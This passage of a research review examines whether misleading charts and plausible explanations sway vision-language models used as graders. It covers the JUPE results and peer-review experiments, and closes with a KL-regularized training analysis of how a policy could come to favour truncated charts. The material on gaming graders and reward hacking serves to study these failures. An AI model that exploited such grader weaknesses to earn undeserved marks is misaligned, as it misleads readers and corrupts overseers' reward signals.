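| Seto and colleagues | 3,140 | 9% | 91% |

Honest charts probably far outnumber misleading ones in the work that a grader marks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 charts are misleading, and that a grader detects 61.5% of those and wrongly flags 38.5% of the rest. These rates are one pair consistent with GPT-5.4's best score. The grader would flag about 62 misleading charts and 346 honest ones. If every flagged chart lost marks, more than five in six of the charts penalized would be honest.

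### Warning the model

A warned model has to take more care with the question it already has, but it doesn't have to say whether the chart is misleading, as it does in a detection test. Li and colleagues tried a warning on six commercial web agents, using the benchmark in which an agent reads a chart and then submits a decision. They told each agent that the dashboard might contain a misleading chart and that it should check the axes, scales, labels and values against its task. The warning ended, "Do not rely on visual salience alone."

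With the warning, average success on the misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. The same agents succeeded on 76.4% of the tasks with honest charts, so the warning closed only about 13% of the gap. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, but several other agents barely changed or got worse.

Even this small gain may overstate the benefit of a warning, because the agents were warned only when the chart was misleading. The designer of a real grader wouldn't know which charts were misleading and would have to attach the warning to all of them. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the warning makes agents suspicious of honest charts, which would reduce or erase the gain.

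GPT-5.4, working through a browser-control program called CUGA, did all 140 pairs of tasks with and without a more detailed set of instructions, a seven-step procedure for checking charts. Under the procedure, the agent had to work out exactly what comparison the task required, inspect the axes and units, and support its choice with printed numbers where it could. If the look of the chart conflicted with the numbers, the agent was to follow the numbers.

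| GPT-5.4 in CUGA | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Success, honest charts | 112 of 140 | 116 of 140 |
| Success, misleading charts | 57 of 140 | 60 of 140 |

With the procedure, the agent succeeded on 20 misleading tasks that it had failed without it, and failed on 17 that it had got right, for a net gain of three. If each changed outcome were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four (McNemar's test, p = 0.74). In one task, the agent went through the same pages both times but chose the wrong browser, Firefox, without the procedure and the right one, Edge, with it. That example alone would give a false impression of the procedure's effect, because nearly as many tasks went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

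The test can't rule out a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 11, a range that includes the 4.8 points from the generic warning. The researchers also point out that the agent may not have followed every step of the procedure it was given.

Tonglet and colleagues gave a much more specific warning. They told three small open models that someone had identified a design flaw in the chart, and then defined that flaw. For a truncated chart, for example, they explained that the axis doesn't start at zero or has a piece missing, which exaggerates the difference between bars. With this warning, Ovis1.6-9B correctly answered seven more of the 143 questions about misleading charts, and Qwen2VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B one more each. None of these gains was statistically significant.

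Tonglet and colleagues regard their result as an upper limit on what warnings can achieve, because a designer could not normally give so precise a warning without first detecting the trick. That is probably true for these three models, but stronger models might make better use of the same information. Li and colleagues gave their stronger agents only the vague warning.

Even when warned that the bars in the home-sales chart exaggerate the increase, a model still has to do the hardest part of the work, which is reading both values and calculating that sales rose by 5.1%. People who learned how truncation works also remained susceptible to it, although they were rating differences rather than answering questions with a right answer.

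### Replacing the picture with a table

Table-based question answering tries to avoid errors caused by a chart's drawing by working from its data instead. A vision-language model first writes out the data as a table. A text-only model then receives the table and the question, without seeing the chart. For home sales, the second model would get two rows, roughly 15,500 for 2015 and 16,300 for 2016, with no record that the axis began at 15,000.

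Redrawing adds another stage. The text-only model uses the table to write a short program that draws a new chart with Matplotlib, a standard charting library. The vision-language model then answers the question from the new chart. If the program fails, the vision-language model gets the original chart.

Tonglet and colleagues compared both methods with milder forms of help, in which the model still saw the original picture, along with its own transcription of the axis labels or the data. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on misleading charts, then on honest ones.

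| What the model receives | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 22.4% / 48.4% | 24.5% / 56.5% | 23.8% / 57.3% |
| Chart and axis labels | 21.7% / 48.4% | 28.0% / 51.6% | 23.8% / 56.5% |
| Chart and data table | 28.0% / 50.0% | 21.0% / 46.8% | 25.9% / 50.8% |
| Data table only (text model answers) | 42.0% / 41.1% | 39.9% / 47.6% | 44.1% / 52.4% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2% / 46.0% | 39.2% / 53.2% | 25.9% / 52.4% |

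Giving the models only the table raised their accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points. These gains are measured from the models' scores in the main experiment, which differ slightly from those in the first row. Redrawing the chart gave significant gains for two of the three models, while the milder forms of help gave no significant gains. Adding the table to the chart helped far less than using the table alone, and Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models relied more on the chart when they had both.

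The improvement in that comparison could partly reflect a better answerer, because a different, text model answered the questions when only the table was provided. The results for ChartGemma, a small model that specialises in charts, suggest that this can happen. ChartGemma was good at writing tables but poor at answering questions. Giving its tables to the text model raised accuracy by 27.3 points on misleading charts, but also by 23.4 points on honest ones, where there was no trick to remove.

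GPT-5 mini, which was better at answering questions than the text model, instead lost accuracy, by 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 points on honest ones. The smaller loss on misleading charts suggests that removing the picture still helped a little, but switching to the weaker model hurt accuracy more. A designer with a strong model would do better to let it answer from its own table, though this experiment didn't test that.

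### What the table costs on honest charts

Relying on the table lowered the three main models' accuracy on honest charts by 5 to 9 points. Transcription introduced wrong values or left out information the question needed. Letting the text model reason step by step before answering recovered much of this loss, and InternVL2.5-8B even scored slightly higher than it had without the table. Redrawing the chart lowered accuracy by less, and those drops were not statistically significant.

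Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading charts are. If a method gains g points on misleading charts and loses h points on honest ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of misleading charts is greater than

h / (g + h).

From the figures in the table, the break-even share of misleading charts is 19% for InternVL2.5-8B, 27% for Qwen2VL-7B and 37% for Ovis1.6-9B. If the actual share is lower, these models would do better overall with the original picture. A gain of nearly 20 points therefore doesn't by itself justify converting every chart. A designer might care about more than average accuracy, though, since errors that favour tricks can do more harm in training than random errors.

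Tonglet and colleagues suggest using a detector to send only suspicious charts for conversion. A reliable detector would solve the problem, but detection is still unreliable, and false alarms would bring back some of the losses on honest charts.

### Which tricks survive the conversion

Converting a chart to a table removes a trick only if the trick lies in the drawing and the model can still read the values correctly. Conversion works best for truncated axes. As an earlier section described, InternVL2.5-8B got most of the tables from these charts right, and the starting point of the axis no longer matters once the numbers are in a table.

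Other tricks cause errors in the transcription itself. InternVL2.5-8B produced correct tables for only 15.4% of charts with an inverted axis, 8.3% of those with three-dimensional effects, and none of those with a dual axis. In one example, it failed to line up the points with the reversed scale, so the text model received wrong numbers and could not detect the mistake. A dual axis would be harmless if the chart were transcribed correctly, because each series would have its own column and there would be no heights to compare.

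The model could easily convert charts to tables when the marks didn't match the printed values, because it could copy the numbers, and 85.7% of those tables were correct. Conversion should also work well for bubbles with radius proportional to value if the designer prints the values. Otherwise, the model has to estimate them from the bubbles' sizes, and the exaggeration is likely to end up in the table.

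A third group of tricks remains after a perfect transcription, because the fault lies in the choice or arrangement of the data. The table omits the same inconvenient years as the chart, keeps the same confusing order of categories, and lists total cases where the chart should have shown cases per person. Redrawing the chart from the table can't fix these faults. It may also bring back a truncated axis, since Matplotlib starts bars at zero by default but fits the axis of a line chart to the data.

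Some of the apparent successes were also lucky. Tonglet and colleagues examined 30 misleading charts by hand. InternVL2.5-8B's tables led to the right answer on 13 of them, but three of those 13 tables were incorrect. This typically happened when the right answer was "not enough information" and the text model chose it because the table was missing some of the chart's values.

The matched pairs from CHARTOM provide a stricter test. If converting charts to tables removed the effect of the drawing, the honest and distorted versions of a chart would produce the same table. For each of the three models, the two tables matched exactly in only 4 of 56 pairs, and partly in another 13 or 14. Some of the mismatches are ordinary reading errors that don't favour either version, but a grader working from these tables would still often get different data for two charts of the same data.

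### Keeping the picture and adding a description

Mahbub and colleagues tried a gentler method on VisDeception, their set of 800 matched pairs. A model first writes a structured description of the chart, based on Vega-Lite, a standard format for specifying charts as text. The description lists the data, the type of mark, the range and direction of each axis, and whether the chart is two- or three-dimensional. The model then answers the question using the description and the original picture.

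The researchers stress that they never told the models to look for deception. But the example description included an optional field called "visual_warnings", which is a fairly clear hint. Models often used the field to note truncated or reversed axes.

The method lowered the Deception Score, the extra error that a misleading chart causes, for eight of the ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.099 to 0.024, a 76% reduction that Mahbub and colleagues highlight. This was the smallest absolute drop of the eight, because the score was already low. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.502 to 0.255. The score rose for the other two models, from 0.109 to 0.135 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.251 to 0.275 for Qwen3-VL-2B.

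A lower Deception Score isn't always an improvement. The score is a difference, so it also falls if the method makes answers about honest charts worse. The losses that Tonglet and colleagues found with transcribed tables make this a real possibility.

The averages also combine tricks on which the method had opposite effects. Mahbub and colleagues broke the results down for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B, the commercial and open models that benefited most:

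| Trick | GPT-4o, before → after | Qwen3-VL-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated axis | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.15 → 0.30 |
| Distorted bubbles | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.51 → 0.65 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.08 → −0.14 |
| Inverted axis | 1.97 → 1.35 | 2.11 → 0.95 |

GPT-4o improved on all four. Qwen3-VL-32B also improved overall, but almost entirely on inverted axes and charts of an unsuitable type, such as a line chart for unconnected categories. It became more vulnerable to truncated axes and distorted bubbles, so a designer who chose this method for its good average could make the problem with truncated axes worse.

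These results seem to conflict with those of Tonglet and colleagues, who found no benefit from giving models a table alongside the picture. The models in VisDeception were mostly newer, and the description they were given covered the axes as well as the data. The measures also differed, since the Deception Score, unlike ordinary accuracy, gives credit for moving closer to the right option. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Both sets of results suggest that a model given the picture may keep using it even when it also has the data.

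### Naming a trick and still falling for it

Mahbub and colleagues looked for the reasons by comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 misleading charts. Flash sometimes transcribed a value wrongly. In other cases, it correctly wrote in its description that the axis was inverted, but then read the trend from the shape of the line as if the axis were normal. Pro also noted the inversion, and took it into account when reading the trend.

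A model can name a trick without correcting for it because correcting takes more steps. To say that the home-sales chart has a truncated axis, a model only needs to read the 15,000 at the foot of the axis. To say how much sales rose, it must read the tops of two bars, calculate the change, and trust the result over the impression the bars give, and it can fail at any of these steps. The experiment with axis labels fits this explanation. Supplying the labels as text didn't help the small models, even though they transcribed labels correctly more often than whole tables.

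As with the visual illusions, the wording of the question matters. Asking "Is this chart misleading?" directs a model to the axis, unlike asking "How much did sales increase?"

A model may also name a trick without having noticed it, by listing faults that charts often have. The false accusations against corrected charts and the interchangeable explanations of the COVID-19 tweets suggest that this happens. In that case, the correct name is not evidence of how the model read the chart, and the model has no insight to apply to the next question.

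A separate rubric item about truncated axes may therefore not protect the rest of the score. The grader could mark that item correctly and still overrate the finding because the bars look so different.

### Checking the original data

Much of the trouble with tables comes from having to extract them from a picture, but in many grading tasks the software already has the data or the code that drew the chart. Seto and colleagues recommend using models to compare charts with their underlying data, a task that uses the models' strength in reading values. None of the experiments above gave a model the true table, so they probably understate how well this approach could work. But a model that ignores its own correct notes, as happened in those experiments, might also ignore correct data.

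A program can detect some tricks without a model. Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues wrote a linter, a program that checks a chart against fixed rules, to detect six of them. It uses a list of each axis's tick marks, with their labels and positions. If the first label on the vertical axis is 15,000, the axis is truncated. If the labels decrease from bottom to top, the axis is inverted. If there are two vertical scales, the chart has a dual axis.

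The linter is also limited by how accurately it can read the axes from an image. On computer-generated charts, the linter and a trained classifier that used the same axis information beat the vision-language models. On real charts, the vision-language models did better, because the program that read tick marks from images had been trained on generated charts and worked poorly on others. A grader that has the plotting code can skip that step and read the exact axis limits from the code.

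A rule can detect that an axis starts at 15,000, but it can't determine whether the axis should start there. A rule applied literally would flag the body-temperature chart from an earlier section, where starting the axis at zero would hide a fever. Checking the axes also can't catch distorted bubbles, although a program with the code could compare each bubble's area with its value.

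## Studies of models in the role of grader

Most of the experiments so far asked models what a chart shows or whether it misleads. A grader has to decide how good a piece of work is, and a chart may be only part of it. Most studies of graders check whether their marks match human marks. A few alter something that shouldn't affect the mark, such as the wording around an answer, and check whether the mark changes.

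### Agreement with people on charts

In *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,090 charts and dashboards from the web. Three online workers rated each one from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and three people experienced in visualisation analysis reviewed the ratings and settled disagreements. Twelve models then rated 648 of the images.

One of the six qualities is data fidelity, or how faithfully the drawing represents the values. A chart trick should lower this score. In the scoring guide for one bar chart of injuries, a 5 requires bar lengths strictly proportional to the values, and a 1 is for major distortions such as truncated axes. Because the guide mentions truncated axes, a grader using it doesn't have to come up with that check on its own.

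GPT-5 agreed with people less on fidelity than on any of the other five qualities. Its overall ratings differed from human ratings by 0.553 points on average, with a correlation of 0.428 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). On fidelity alone, the average difference was 0.862 points and the correlation was 0.255. Xie and colleagues describe fidelity as a relatively strong area for models, which isn't true of GPT-5.

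A comparison with a very lazy grader puts the fidelity result in perspective. If a grader's ratings have a correlation of r with people's ratings, its mean squared error can't be smaller than

(1 − r²) × variance of the human ratings.

Xie and colleagues also trained a small specialised grader, whose fidelity scores had a mean squared error of 0.747 and a correlation of 0.574 with human ratings. The variance of the human ratings is therefore at most 0.747 / (1 − 0.574²), or about 1.11. A program that gave every chart the average human rating would have a mean squared error equal to that variance, so its scores would have been closer to the human ratings than GPT-5's, which had a mean squared error of 1.22. Some of GPT-5's error may be general leniency or severity, which wouldn't affect how it ranks charts, but its correlation of 0.255 means that it ranked them poorly too.

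This doesn't show that distorted charts fooled GPT-5. The charts came from the web without their source data, so neither the people nor the models could check the drawings against the numbers. There were also no undistorted versions for comparison. GPT-5 may have been right in some of the cases where it disagreed with the raters.

Models also had trouble comparing two designs. In *VisPuzzle*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that combines several charts into one design, and had 20 people compare 60 pairs of its designs. GPT-5.2 rated each design separately from 1 to 5. Its ratings agreed with the majority's choice on 60.0% of the pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash's on 58.3%, one pair fewer. A coin toss would agree on 50%, or a little less because people could also call a tie. With only 60 pairs, GPT-5.2's true rate could be from about 47% to 71%.

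Agreement is much higher when graders get detailed rubrics. *DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that build and revise charts in spreadsheets and in code. Experts spent about six hours on each rubric, dividing good work into separate items. Gemini 2.5 Flash and human graders marked more than 3,000 items from 210 tasks. Weighted κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.821 between the model and the human graders and 0.903 between two people.

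In *CHARTANNO*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) had models add labels, arrows and other annotations to existing charts. The grader received the instruction, the new chart and a finished reference chart, and rated five specific aspects. Across 90 charts, GPT-5.4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.867 with the average ratings of three people.

| Study | What the grader had besides the chart | Agreement with people |
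|---|---|---|
| VisJudge-Bench (Xie and colleagues) | Scoring guide | GPT-5: correlation 0.428 overall, 0.255 on fidelity |
| VisPuzzle (Wang and colleagues) | Analysis task, general criteria | GPT-5.2: same choice on 60.0% of pairs |
| DV-World (Meng and colleagues) | Detailed rubric | Gemini 2.5 Flash: weighted κ 0.821 |
| ChartAnno (Chen and colleagues) | Instruction, reference chart, detailed rubric | GPT-5.4: rank correlation 0.867 |

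These are four different statistics, so they can't be compared exactly. But the contrast is too large to come only from the choice of statistic, and the questions probably explain much of it. Two graders will usually agree on whether a label names the right country, but less often on whether a design is good. A reference chart also helps, because the grader can look for differences instead of working out what a good chart would be. Chen and colleagues mention a similar benchmark, AnnoBench, in which the graders had no reference and agreed with people inconsistently.

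The raters and the work being graded also differed. ChartAnno's human raters were three of the study's authors, who presumably understood the rubric the same way, while the ratings in VisJudge-Bench began with online workers. The agents in DV-World ranged from very poor to fairly competent, and graders can agree more easily about work that varies so much than about 60 pairs of designs from one program. None of the four studies changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rubrics.

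### Why agreement with people is not enough

A grader can match people perfectly and still fall for a chart trick if people fall for it too. Suppose a panel rates how convincing the home-sales chart is, giving the honest version 3 out of 5 and the truncated version 4. A grader that gives the same two ratings agrees completely with the panel, but the truncated axis has swayed both. Truncation is the trick most likely to cause this, since it raises both people's and models' ratings of the same difference.

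Agreement with people about ordinary charts is even less reassuring, because a grader can achieve it without checking for truncated axes. The scoring formula used by the program in the VisPuzzle study agreed with people on 80.0% of the pairs, far more than GPT-5.2 did. The formula combines relevance to the task, a compact and balanced layout, and consistent colours, fonts and styling, but it does not check whether an axis exaggerates a difference.

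Checking a chart's data doesn't necessarily catch a misleading design. For some tasks in DV-World, half of the score comes from comparing the table behind the new chart with a correct table. A chart with a truncated axis would get full marks for that half if its table were correct.

Training a grader on human ratings can also pass on people's weaknesses. The specialised grader from Xie and colleagues learned to predict human ratings, which raised the correlation between its fidelity scores and people's to more than twice GPT-5's. The grader could learn to mark down distortions that the raters noticed, but it would also have learned to give good marks to charts whose distortions fooled them.

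Disagreement between a model's scores and people's is sometimes a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one chart 2.33 because it had two vertical axes, while people gave it 3.56. Xie and colleagues present this as an example of a model being too severe. But the students in Rho's experiment answered only 16% of questions about dual-axis charts correctly, so people's higher score is weak evidence that the chart is harmless. Judging Gemini's score fairly would require the chart's data and the comparison that readers were supposed to make.

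### Answers that come with an explanation

The clearest evidence on what sways a grader concerns text rather than charts. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called JUPE, which keeps the image, question and answer the same and changes only the explanation.

The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models then judged each answer on a four-step scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They saw the image and the question but no reference answer.

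In the baseline, the graders saw only the answer. In the other versions, GPT-5.4 mini added 80 to 100 words in support of it. The added text was an ordinary justification, the step-by-step reasoning that had come with the answer, or a rewrite designed to persuade with one of 41 techniques, such as compliments and threats. The two controls were a block of generic filler about "key visual elements" and the reasoning from a different question.

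| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

An ordinary justification lowered the graders' rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, and deliberate persuasion didn't lower it more. The filler had almost no effect, so the text has to support the particular answer to sway the graders. When the text clearly belonged to a different question, the graders rejected far more answers, both right and wrong.

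Even when a grader had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for the filler.

Some of these mistakes were on questions the graders could answer. Cai and colleagues made a second set of 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The graders got 93.2% of these questions right when they answered themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation, and 77% when a persuasive explanation was included. The drop is smaller than on the main set, but difficulty reading the images can't easily explain it.

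### Better judgement or a lower bar?

Explanations made the graders accept more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to find out whether the graders had become worse at telling the two apart or just more lenient.

According to the theory, a grader accepts an answer if its impression that the answer is right exceeds a cutoff. Right answers give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so those from right and wrong answers form overlapping bell curves.

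*Discriminability*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It is zero if the grader can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The *decision criterion*, written c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the centres. A negative c means that the grader leans towards accepting. With W as the share of wrong answers rejected and R as the share of right answers rejected,

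d′ = z(W) − z(R)

c = ½ [z(W) + z(R)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

With no explanation, the average rejection rates were 0.424 and 0.233 (z = −0.19 and −0.73), so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With an ordinary justification, the rates were 0.297 and 0.126 (z = −0.53 and −1.15), so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The distance between the curves (d′) hardly changed, but the cutoff (c) moved well towards acceptance.

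Cai and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each grader and then averaged them, which gives slightly different figures. On average, d′ rose by 0.04 (95% interval −0.16 to +0.26) and c fell by 0.39 (−0.50 to −0.29). This is good evidence that the graders' threshold dropped, but there is no clear evidence that their ability to tell right from wrong changed.

Greater leniency is easy to miss in an ordinary accuracy score. The graders' overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, because they also accepted more right answers, which nearly offset the extra wrong ones they accepted. But the leniency still matters when only some answers come with a plausible explanation, because equally good answers then get different verdicts.

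The same calculation for the chart questions gives a less worrying picture:

| Questions and condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| All, ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Charts, answer only | 43.8% | 25.0% | 0.52 | −0.42 |
| Charts, ordinary justification | 35.6% | 13.0% | 0.76 | −0.75 |

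On chart questions, an ordinary justification lowered graders' rejection rate by 8.2 points for wrong answers and 12.0 points for right ones. Graders again became more lenient, but d′ rose, which suggests that explanations may have helped them recognise correct chart readings. This is plausible because an explanation that points to the right bar or line helps a grader who then checks it. However, the chart questions are only part of the 180, and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so the apparent benefit could be due to chance. Persuasive rewrites had a less favourable effect, lowering the rejection rate by 11.1 points for wrong answers and 12.7 points for right ones.

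Results also varied between graders. When they saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 percentage points on average for the eight open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial ones. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 61.5% to 67.7% with an ordinary justification and was also the best grader without one. Luna was less consistent, because explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

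Cai and colleagues ran the commercial graders at each provider's lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. However, asking the graders to reason before giving a verdict didn't remove the effect, and neither did switching to numerical scores. Explanations raised the marks for wrong answers most when the answer and explanation formed a single piece of writing, by 20% to 23% of the scale, compared with about 14% in the main format. A report that explains its reasoning throughout looks more like that single piece of writing than like an answer with a separate explanation.

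Simply telling ten graders to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by an average of 25% in relative terms, but the effect varied by model. The rate rose 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B and fell 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

Changing the image can also sway a grader. In the photograph questions, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around whatever object the answer named, even when the answer was wrong. Twelve graders rejected 73.0% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 57.5% of those with an explanation, and 50.3% of those with both an explanation and a box. The box accurately marked the object named, but it was not evidence that the answer was right.

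A misleading chart in a report could work much as these explanations do, since it supports a claim in a form that looks like evidence. JUPE doesn't test this analogy, because its charts came from ordinary question sets and were never changed.

### Detail and captions

Graders may also favour answers simply because they contain more information. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied graders that choose between two answers to a question about an image. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly says that the name isn't visible, while the other gives a name and claims that it is carved on a bench. The grader chose the answer with the made-up name, although when the same model was asked the question directly, it answered that the picture didn't show the name.

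Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then split the pairs by whether people had preferred that answer. On one benchmark, GPT-4o as a grader was 59.0 points less accurate when people had preferred the less informative answer. The gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 40.6 points. Longer answers tend to be more informative, but equalising the answers' lengths only reduced GPT-4o's gap to 44.6 points.

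These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. People usually preferred the more informative answer, but some of their choices were mistakes. Mistaken labels will therefore make up a larger share of the smaller group, where people chose the less informative answer, and a good grader will seem to fail there. Correcting for this would shrink the gaps but is unlikely to remove differences of 40 points or more.

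Zou and colleagues also found that removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 66.5% to 65.5% on one benchmark and from 61.1% to 57.9% on another. In JUPE, by contrast, replacing the image with a blank one lowered discriminability in 40 of 44 combinations of grader and condition. The models in JUPE are mostly newer, and its questions have a right answer that depends on the picture. When graders choose between two pieces of prose, they can often guess which one people preferred without looking at the image. So a grader may use the chart when a rubric item depends on it but largely ignore it when judging which report reads better.

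Captions could similarly influence a grader by suggesting what a figure shows. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) took captions from scientific papers and added two or three plausible but false claims about the figure to each. Eight models then described the figures. The resistance score is the share of false claims on which the description follows the image instead of the caption.

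The strongest models largely ignored the false claims in the captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 91.3 out of 100 for the quality of their descriptions, about the same as with the original captions. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open model, had a resistance score of 0.05, meaning it repeated nearly all of the false claims. For most models, a caption with false claims still produced better descriptions than no caption, because the rest of the caption was accurate and helped them cover more of the figure.

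The models were describing figures rather than grading them, and a grader might treat a caption differently. A description has to follow the figure closely, while a grader can accept the caption as a summary and move on to the next criterion. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that recent models rely on whatever text accompanies a chart. They also suggest that the choice of grader matters, since developers often use small open models to save money.

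Oamen and colleagues found a different weakness when they blurred labels that a reader couldn't work out from the rest of the figure. GPT-5.2 made up the unreadable content in 96% of cases, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. A grader that fills in unreadable labels could fail to mark the chart down for them.

### Figures in AI peer review

Peer review is the closest these studies come to grading a whole report with figures. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each model reviewed every paper twice, once from the text alone and once from the text with its figures, and scored it from 1 to 10.

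Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2. Scores rose in every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected.

The models may give a paper a higher score with its figures because it looks more complete. A careful reviewer could also score it higher with the figures, since without them some of the results are missing and the text may refer to plots that aren't there.

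The figures probably didn't raise the models' scores by revealing the papers' merits, because the models could barely tell good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections 3.4 on average and the clear acceptances 6.8, while the models' scores from text alone ranged only from 7.0 to 7.2 across all the groups.

Second, the models caught fewer errors when they had the figures. Alharbi inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the abstract where the results give 2.25. Qwen found 11% of the errors from text alone and 6% with the figures, and Pixtral found 18% and 14%. Some of the errors were false statements about a figure, and neither model reliably caught these by checking the figure. The lower detection rate doesn't prove that the figures made the models credulous, because a longer input may leave less attention for each sentence, but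 it gives little reason to think the figures made the reviews more rigorous.

A one-sentence instruction to verify claims raised the share of errors detected from 12.1% to 22.2% across both models. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had not received, so comments about a figure in an AI review are poor evidence that the model looked at it.

Both models are old by current standards, and newer ones may well review more carefully. Pixtral's scores barely moved, so the effect doesn't hold across even these two models. Alharbi also left the figures unchanged. Replacing them with figures from another paper would help separate the effect of having figures from the effect of what they show, much as the mismatched explanations did in JUPE.

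### The missing direct test

None of these studies directly tests whether a chart trick earns a better mark, because none compares a grader's marks for the same work with an honest chart and with a truncated, area-distorted or dual-axis version. Cai and colleagues kept the charts fixed and changed the text. Alharbi added and removed figures without distorting them. Xie and colleagues had marks for charts but no matched pairs. The experiments with matched pairs asked for answers about the data or decisions based on it, rather than marks.

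Such a test would be fairly cheap to run, but it needs more than two versions of a report. If it used only accurate reports, truncation could look unprofitable, because a grader that goes by the shapes may mark a report down for contradicting its chart. The test should also include a report which claims that home sales soared:

| Text of the report | Chart | Likely mark from a grader that goes by the shapes |
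|---|---|---|
| "Rose by about 5%" | Honest | High |
| "Rose by about 5%" | Truncated | Lower, because text and chart seem to conflict |
| "Soared" | Honest | Low, because text and chart seem to conflict |
| "Soared" | Truncated | High, and undeserved |

A grader that reads the ticks and checks the axis would give the exaggerated report a low mark with either chart. Including both texts would also allow the same analysis as in JUPE. If the truncated chart raised the marks of both reports, it would have made the grader more lenient, perhaps because the chart looks more striking. If it raised only the mark of the exaggerated report, it would have made the grader worse at telling the two apart.

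The test would also need a harmless change, such as a different bar colour, to show how much marks move when nothing important has changed. Four or five reports would be enough to find a dramatic effect, but training can also respond to small differences, so the test would have to be large. If a grader's marks for the same report vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two marks has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Detecting an average shift of 0.1 points would then take roughly 400 pairs of marks, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success.

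Whether a misleading chart fools an AI grader could depend on the rubric. In the scheme used by Xie and colleagues, which covers six qualities, a chart with a truncated axis should lose marks for data fidelity. But it might gain marks for insight discovery, which covers how well a chart reveals trends and patterns, because truncation can make a small rise fill the whole chart. Under a rubric without a fidelity item, the chart might gain those marks without losing any for the distortion.

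## What would have to hold for training to reward distorted charts

Training can produce misleading charts without any intent to mislead. For this to happen, the model being trained must already use a chart trick occasionally, because training can only reinforce what the model produces. The grader must also score charts with the trick higher on average than charts without it, and no study has yet tested directly whether graders do this. Finally, the rest of the reward, such as a check on the axis, must not cancel the gain.

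### How a bonus changes the odds

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities while it chases reward. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy produces an output y, π(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average R(y) − β × average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where both averages are over the trained policy's outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the policy hasn't changed and grows as it moves away.

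*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for log π(y) gives log π₀(y) + R(y)/β plus a constant, so

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

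Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The constant cancels when we compare two outputs, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out. So if a report with a truncated chart earns d more than the same report with an honest one,

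new odds of truncation = old odds × exp(d/β).

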